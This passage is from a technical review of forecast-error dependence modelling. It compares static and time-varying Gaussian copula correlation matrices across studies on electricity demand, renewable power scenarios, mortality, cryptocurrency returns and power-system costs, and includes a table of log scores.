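Similar dates may have done well because, as in the earlier two-site example, they remove most of what the forecasts already predict, which here is probably the seasonal pattern. A Gaussian copula with one matrix of past forecast errors would remove it too, but Schefzik's comparison doesn't include one. The experiment therefore shows that similar dates do better than arbitrary ones, but not that several error matrices would do better than one.

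### Electricity demand and renewable power

Gioia and colleagues come closer to that test. They fitted their models to data from 2014 to 2017, then forecast each month of 2018 one day ahead, refitting monthly. Three competing models use a static Gaussian copula. Each model's log score is the score it would have if the regions were independent plus the contribution of the dependence. The table's figures for that contribution are differences between the published scores.

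| Model | Score if regions are independent | Contribution of dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static copula, normal marginals | −646 | −3,140 | −3,786 |
| Static copula, skewed marginals | −791 | −3,129 | −3,920 |
| Static copula, skewed marginals with separate tails | −822 | −3,153 | −3,975 |
| Matrix varies with calendar | −327 | −3,342 | −3,669 |
| Matrix varies with calendar, wind and sun | −744 | −3,338 | −4,082 |

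One static matrix achieved about 94% of the gain from modelling dependence. The varying matrices added the other 6%, enough to make the model with calendar, wind and sun the best in the table. Fissler and Hoga's result implies that these contributions are only roughly comparable, because the models' marginals differ. The varying matrices made little difference for sums of neighbouring regions. For five larger regions, the variogram score with *p* = 0.5 was 2,181 for the model with calendar, wind and sun and between 2,181 and 2,183 for the static copulas.

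The estimated changes in correlation are plausible. Errors in London and the West Midlands were more strongly correlated during the morning and evening ramps than at midday, and correlations rose across the country around the end of the year, when holidays make demand hard to predict everywhere. One extra matrix for the holiday period might capture part of this, but it would need strong pooling because the record contains only a few holidays.

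*A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation* (2025) compares a static copula matrix with one that a neural network changes from day to day. The network estimated high correlations between hours when wind or solar output was steady and much lower ones when it rose or fell quickly. If real errors behave the same way, a pooled matrix makes scenarios too smooth during ramps. That could explain why Yao and colleagues' single Gaussian copula failed to reproduce the largest ramps in a computing cluster's power use. However, these estimates for particular days are weaker evidence than a held-out score.

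### Regions, markets and decisions

*Mortality Modeling and Forecasting with the Actuaries Climate Index* (2025) fits copulas to the PITs of male mortality, female mortality and two series of temperature extremes, both by region and for all regions together. A Student-t copula usually fitted better than a Gaussian one, and the study keeps a single t copula for all regions because it is simpler. With four variables, each matrix has only six correlations, so separate matrices would be feasible. But the study compares the copulas on the data used to fit them, so it doesn't show which would forecast better.

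The cryptocurrency model in *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* also uses one copula for all conditions. On days when several assets had extreme returns, its CRPS was 0.0032, compared with 0.0036 and 0.0037 for two models that learn the marginals and the dependence together. The CRPS scores one asset at a time, so this result reflects the marginals and doesn't show whether crashes need their own copula.

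A better matrix may not help if the Gaussian form is wrong. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) compared the cost of running a power system using scenarios with the same marginals but different dependence. With forecast errors scaled to eight times their normal size, scenarios with the real dependence cost 0.65% less than independent ones, but scenarios from a Gaussian copula with the real correlation matrix cost 0.90% more. The study suggests that the cause is the Gaussian copula's weakness with joint extremes, and a Gaussian copula with a separate matrix for storms would have the same weakness.
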